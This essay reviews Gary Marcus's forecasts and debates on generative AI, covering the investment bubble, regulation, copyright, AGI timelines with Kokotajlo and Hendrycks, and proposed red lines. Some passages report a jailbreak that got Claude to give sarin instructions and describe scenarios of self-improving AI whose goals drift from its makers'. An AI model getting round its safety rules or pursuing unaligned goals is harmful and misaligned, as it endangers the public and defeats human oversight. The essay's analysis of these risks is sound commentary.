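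In the summer of 2024, Marcus predicted that the generative AI bubble would soon collapse. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus (2024) said he regretted having just written an article for *WIRED* that predicted a collapse in 2025, because he now expected it "days or weeks from now, not months". Later in the post he gave a looser estimate, "likely before the end of the calendar year". Mind Matters (2024) dates the post to 3 August. He meant a financial collapse, in which investors would cut their spending and some billion-dollar companies might fold, but the technology would survive. Another post from that summer, *Five signs that the GenAI honeymoon* (Marcus, 2024), gave the bubble's dates as "November, 2022 - July 2024, RIP".

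The keynote came out two weeks after the August post, and its notes are more cautious. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, Marcus predicted a "possible upcoming 'AI winter'" because of inflated valuations, a lack of profits and promises that companies couldn't keep. An AI winter is a long slump in funding and interest, such as the one from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Ben Goertzel, who gave his view after the questions, seems to have expected spending on LLMs to fall while still seeing a business in them, judging by readers' comments under a post by Marcus about the talk. One reader agreed with Goertzel that investment in LLMs would crash, but expected investors to move to other kinds of AI. Another disputed his point that companies could build valuable specialised products on top of LLMs.

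The crash didn't come in 2024 or 2025. Marcus had his best moment in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users and Sam Altman talked about a bubble. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, wrote that the backlash was validating what Marcus had been saying for years. Marcus had become more careful about timing. In *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, he answered his own question with "Hard to say, but definitely not out of the question". In a later post, he still expected a collapse "sooner or later", but set no deadline by which the forecast could be proved wrong.

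He had also told The Star in May 2025 that "nobody's going to make much money off it", because the systems were expensive to run and every company had the same product. If that was a prediction about sales, it was badly wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, at $100 billion by July 2026. Anthropic's figure counts sales through partners in full. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI's valuation, which Marcus had doubted at $29 billion, was $500 billion by October 2025.

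OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. In November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank noted that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

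Marcus was therefore wrong about demand, but his point about costs still holds. A crash could still come, but it wouldn't make his forecast for 2024 correct. Anyone who sold their AI shares on his advice in August 2024 would have missed more than two years of growth.

He also guessed that OpenAI would make up for weak sales to businesses by becoming a surveillance company and selling people's data, perhaps to governments. His thin evidence was that OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, on its board and that Altman had invested in a webcam company. In early 2026, OpenAI took a more ordinary step and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, matched to the subject of the conversation.

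### What he thought had gone wrong in Silicon Valley

*Taming Silicon Valley* has a chapter on the "moral descent" of the technology industry, and Marcus spent five minutes of his keynote on the same theme. His main example was Microsoft. In 2016 the company took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of release, after it began repeating Nazi slogans that users had fed it. In 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. This time Microsoft patched the product and kept it available. Marcus thought the response was different because ChatGPT's success had shown companies how much money was at stake. He compared them to factories that dump chemicals in a river and leave society to clean up. The harms he meant were deepfakes, fraud and discrimination in hiring.

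Hendrix suggested the companies would say they took these problems seriously and were already working on them. Marcus agreed that they would say so, but thought they had "no idea what to do about it". He believed this was also why executives talked so much about AI destroying humanity. He couldn't rule out such scenarios and was glad some people studied them, but he thought they drew attention away from harms already happening. He suggested that the worst culprit might be Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for warning of extinction while doing nothing to slow the race.

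That may or may not be fair to Amodei, but we can't use an executive's motives to judge how big the danger is. Many people who warn about extinction have no AI product to sell, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a past guest on the show.

Marcus had a separate worry about giving machines moral principles, which comes from his account of hallucination. A system can follow an abstract rule such as "do no harm" only if it can recognise harm in situations it hasn't met before. He told Hoffmann that an LLM told not to discriminate will tend to repeat the stereotypes in its training data. In 2025 he added the case of Claude, whose standing instructions forbid help with chemical weapons. The researcher Adam Gleave used a simple jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's rules, and obtained pages of instructions for making the nerve agent sarin. By December Marcus was saying of LLMs, in Axios' *Gary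 Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), that "you can't really align them". One jailbreak shows that a determined person can get past a rule, which matters a great deal for weapons, but it doesn't prove that broader claim, because the rule may still work on most other occasions.

### Copyright

Marcus called training AI on copyrighted books, songs and pictures the biggest "land grab" in the history of intellectual property. With the film artist Reid Southen, he had shown that image generators asked for an Italian plumber would draw Nintendo's character Mario. Anyone would recognise Mario, but a user might not recognise a close copy of a little-known photographer's work, and the photographer could then sue. The program can't warn the user because it can't trace its sources. OpenAI had told the House of Lords that it couldn't build its models without copyrighted material,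 and Marcus replied that it could pay for licences.

American courts have since given him part of what he wanted. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Three months later the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for the piracy, so the payment doesn't establish that a company must pay to train on a book it obtained legally.

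### Which of his remedies exist now?

The keynote notes list five proposals: disclosure of training data, full disclosure of testing, independent audits, a national AI agency and a global one. Marcus added two more when speaking to Hendrix: public money for research into other kinds of AI, and tax incentives for AI that benefits society. Freethink set out the usual objections that regulation slows progress, costs jobs and investment, and favours big companies that can afford the paperwork. Marcus saw these as reasons to write rules carefully and keep the field open to newcomers. He also worried about who gets to write the rules. According to a count cited in his book, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

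The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and a California law with a similar aim took effect in January 2026. Marcus had asked for a full manifest so that companies could work out whom to pay, but a novelist can rarely tell from a summary whether a particular book was included. On testing, California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. It covers much less of the everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, that Marcus thought more pressing.

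Independent audits depend mostly on AI companies' consent. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups, and it can ask them to delay publication. These voluntary arrangements give outsiders a closer look than Marcus might have expected in 2024.

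His proposed national agency would work like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines are safe so that senators don't have to. He told Hendrix that Congress was unlikely to create one soon, and it hasn't. The US government now exercises some of the powers he wanted the agency to have. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October article in *Lawfare*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Marcus wanted experts to make such decisions in the open, but in early November the administration was still refusing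 to release information about how the framework operates.

No global agency exists. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it can only advise. Marcus had also hoped that the public might force the industry to act by giving up generative AI for six months, though he didn't expect this to happen. More than a billion people now use AI.

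## What did Marcus, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks disagree about in 2025?

Marcus, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks disagreed mainly about how soon AGI would arrive and whether the world should try to stop companies from building it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and helped create MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, two widely used tests of AI models. The chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025) gives the order of the arguments. A machine-made summary with the same title (2025) includes some of the speakers' words without attribution, but the subject usually makes clear who was speaking.

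### Kokotajlo's case for 2028

Kokotajlo had become well known two months earlier for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he wrote with Scott Alexander and others. In it, a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, and by the end of 2027 it has a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But by the debate his median for AGI was 2028, meaning he thought it was as likely to come before then as after.

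He called one of his methods "benchmarks plus gaps". It extends the trend on existing tests to estimate when AI systems will reach the top scores, then adds the time they will need to learn what the tests leave out. For *AI 2027* the main test was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take a person about a day. The forecasters then added time for gaps such as working in a huge codebase or managing without quick feedback. They ran the calculation many times with different guesses for each gap, which gave a range of dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming job at an AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. In their forecast, these coders then speed up AI research, which produces better coders and accelerates progress further.

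The 10^45 FLOP thought experiment starts with far more computation than any developer has used. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. The show's notes place the experiment just after "bio-anchors", a method that estimates the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with brains and evolution. Ajeya Cotra, who developed it in 2020, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed roughly 10^41 FLOP. With 10^45, a developer could in principle rerun evolution thousands of times, so even someone who thinks little of current methods should expect AGI at that point. The biggest training runs in 2025 used a few times 10^26 FLOP. The dispute is therefore about how much computation AGI needs between that amount and 10^45, a gap of roughly nineteen factors of ten.

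If bigger computers and better algorithms together supply one factor of ten a year, it takes nine and a half years to get halfway through that range. Spreading the probability evenly over the range therefore gives a median date of late 2034, not 2028. To get an earlier date, Kokotajlo has to believe that AGI lies near the bottom of the range, and his main evidence was how fast AI was improving at programming. The experiment also doesn't show that a bigger language model would be enough. Evolution changed the structure of brains as well as their size, and Marcus has always said that neural networks lack structure.

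### The gaps that Marcus named in 2001

Marcus objected to the second step of Kokotajlo's method. "I still see exactly the same gaps", he said of the problems he had described in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and he saw "some quantitative improvement but no principled solution". The book named three things that a mind needs and that the networks of its time lacked: rules over variables, structured representations in which parts combine into wholes, and a way to keep track of individuals as distinct from kinds. If nobody knows how to close a gap, a forecaster has little basis for predicting that it will close in eighteen months.

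Marcus again used chess as evidence. A chapter called "Current AI Can't Play Chess Reliably" is followed by one on whether tools and neurosymbolic AI can fill the gaps. Marcus can accept the objection that a model can run a chess program, because he counts a model with such a tool as a hybrid. But running a chess program doesn't show whether the model can keep track of a situation for which nobody has written a program.

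He also complained that benchmarks were contaminated. If test questions or close copies of them are in the training data, a high score may only show memory. According to a remark in the machine-made summary, models' results on new problems are "not good" once testers rule this out. He had recent evidence from March 2025, when researchers gave leading models the problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Experts graded the full proofs, and every model scored below 5%. But a month after the debate, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that contamination couldn't explain because the problems were new.

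Marcus expected the superhuman coder to develop as driverless cars had, with a long gap between a good demonstration and a product people can rely on. A Stanford car drove itself across more than 130 miles of desert in 2005, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix until fifteen years later. The analogy is weaker for programming, because a programmer can run tests and discard code that fails, while a car can't undo a mistake on the road. It fits better for the parts of research where it takes months to find out whether an idea was good.

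Kokotajlo agreed that there were gaps, and that passing every benchmark wouldn't amount to AGI. But his forecast required only an AI good enough at programming and research to work on the remaining problems itself, so the debaters spent six minutes on the superhuman coder and another five on whether AI would "become Jeff Dean", a celebrated Google engineer. Marcus proposed an alternative scenario in which progress comes from a shift to neurosymbolic AI. Both scenarios could come true if automated researchers make that shift.

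### What has happened to the forecasts

The best-known evidence on programming comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

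The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that in early 2026 it rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve with its successor less than three months later. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR then built harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then.

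That is much closer to what Kokotajlo expected than to what Marcus did. Marcus can still point out that a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and METR found the sort of weakness he would predict. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI hype, wasn't surprised. But Kinniment and her colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

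The evidence from chess is less clear. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for language models playing without help from chess programs. OpenAI's o3 won, beating Grok 4 four games to none in the final, but Kimi K2 lost all its games because it kept proposing illegal moves. By October 2026 Epoch AI was testing models on puzzles so hard that a human player rated 2400, about the strength of an international master, solved only 15 out of 20. But each puzzle gives the model the position, so these tests don't show whether models lose track of the board over a whole game, which was Marcus's complaint.

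The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in late 2025 and then shortened them sharply. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the contributors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus had ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027.

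### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus also made a bet with Brundage on 30 December 2024, shortly after Brundage left OpenAI, where he had advised on preparing for AGI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

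| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
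| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide. One system doesn't have to do everything, but ten separate specialised systems won't count, and each task should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. At these odds, Brundage should expect to profit only if his chance of winning is above 91%. He loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which few people alive could do. A reader commented under the announcement that these went well beyond AGI. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025.

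*2025 in AI predictions* reproduces Marcus's forecast from early that year that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by December. At the end of the year, Marcus judged that none had solved more than four, "or maybe any". The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have since brought two of the hardest tasks much closer. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery and how much human steering to allow. An amendment gave the proof task an exact standard, requiring the AI to translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

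The video-game task may be harder for AI than for a teenager, which would hurt Brundage's side of the bet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. Marcus still has the easier side of the bet, but partly because of those prizes. A win for him wouldn't show that the gaps he described in 2001 remain.

### Aligning a model and aligning a process

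Hendrycks was less concerned with the exact date of AGI than with the moment when AI systems take over AI research entirely, which he called an intelligence recursion. Each generation of AI designs the next, perhaps within weeks, and the final one may be far more capable than anything people have tested. He therefore distinguished aligning an early superintelligence, which he called "more model-level", from aligning "a sort of recursion that gives rise to superintelligence", which he called "more process-level".

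A developer can examine one model before release, see how it behaves and retrain it if necessary. In a recursion, the developer needs assurance about models that don't exist yet. If each generation had, say, a 99% chance of passing its makers' intentions on intact, the chance that they would survive a hundred generations would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. People could in theory check every generation, but anyone who stops to check loses time to rivals who don't.

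None of the three thought alignment was in good shape. One speaker, almost certainly Hendrycks given the subject, complained that companies don't use known methods for making models resist adversarial attacks because these lower scores by "maybe a percent or two in MMLU", the test Hendrycks helped create. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours later in 2025 that nobody could yet decide what values an advanced AI would have, because the alignment problem was unsolved. Marcus doubted that LLMs can follow an abstract moral rule, which also suggests alignment was in poor shape, but he drew a much less frightening conclusion from this.

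A month before the MLST debate, Marcus had argued about the risk with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI catastrophe. The notes to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) describe a disagreement over whether "P(doom)" is about 50% or less than 1%, with Marcus on the low side. P(doom) usually means the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control. Marcus's low figure is therefore compatible with a higher risk of lesser disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions. Even a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so he had reason to want strict rules while thinking doom very unlikely.

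### Stop, slow down or deter

All three agreed that AGI could bring great abundance and that companies were putting capability ahead of safety. Marcus opened the policy discussion by asking why everyone assumed that stopping was impossible. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and had since become more pessimistic about politics. He thought technology companies were so acquisitive that a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs seemed unlikely, and that the case for stopping grew stronger without a political answer to job losses.

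Kokotajlo agreed that stopping would be reasonable if the current course led to a terrible outcome, but he preferred to go slowly. Developers would build capabilities step by step, show one another what they were doing and argue about safety before each further step. He has since developed this approach at length in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan to delay superintelligence that he discussed with Lawfare in 2026.

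Hendrycks doubted that anyone could stop AI development now, and wanted states to concentrate on preventing a recursion, in which AI automates AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy*, his March 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to do this. A state that saw a rival about to automate AI research would have reason to fear permanent domination, so it would threaten to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or in the extreme by bombing data centres. That threat would deter both sides from trying. Hendrycks expected skirmishes along the way, and treaties eventually. The plan's weakness is that both sides have to recognise when someone is close to a recursion, and automation tends to be gradual.

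The debate's three red lines closely follow that paper:

1. No fully automated AI self-improvement.
2. No release of AI agents with expert skills in virology or cyberattack unless they have strong safeguards. (The machine-made summary has "neurology", evidently a transcription error.)
3. No weak security around the weights of models above a certain level of capability, so that criminals or terrorists can't steal them.

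### How close are the red lines now?

The first is closer than it was, and some forecasts put it very close. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI. He puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR described much of it as open to several interpretations. Doubling the speed of research that people still direct is also some way short of automating it completely.

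On the second line, models had reached the skill level before the debate took place. In April 2025, o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on a test, which Hendrycks helped design, of troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialities. Safeguards are now what matters. Developers have added filters for biological questions, but jailbreaks like the one that produced instructions for sarin show that a filter can fail. In cybersecurity, the line looks crossed, or nearly so. Epoch AI found signs in mid-2026 that AI was finding software flaws at scale. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) counted the wave of hacks people were calling "Black October" among generative AI's harms.

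The third line may never have held. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that security experts at leading AI companies assume Chinese spies are already inside, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". Security also doesn't help when developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do.

No government has adopted any of the three as a binding limit. The closest is a clause in the EU's AI Act that requires developers of the most capable models to give them adequate cybersecurity, but it sets no level of capability at which weights must be locked away. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. In Washington the argument is still about who should make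 the rules. On 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump, Marcus said in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves, while Trump said that the United States must not lose its lead over China.
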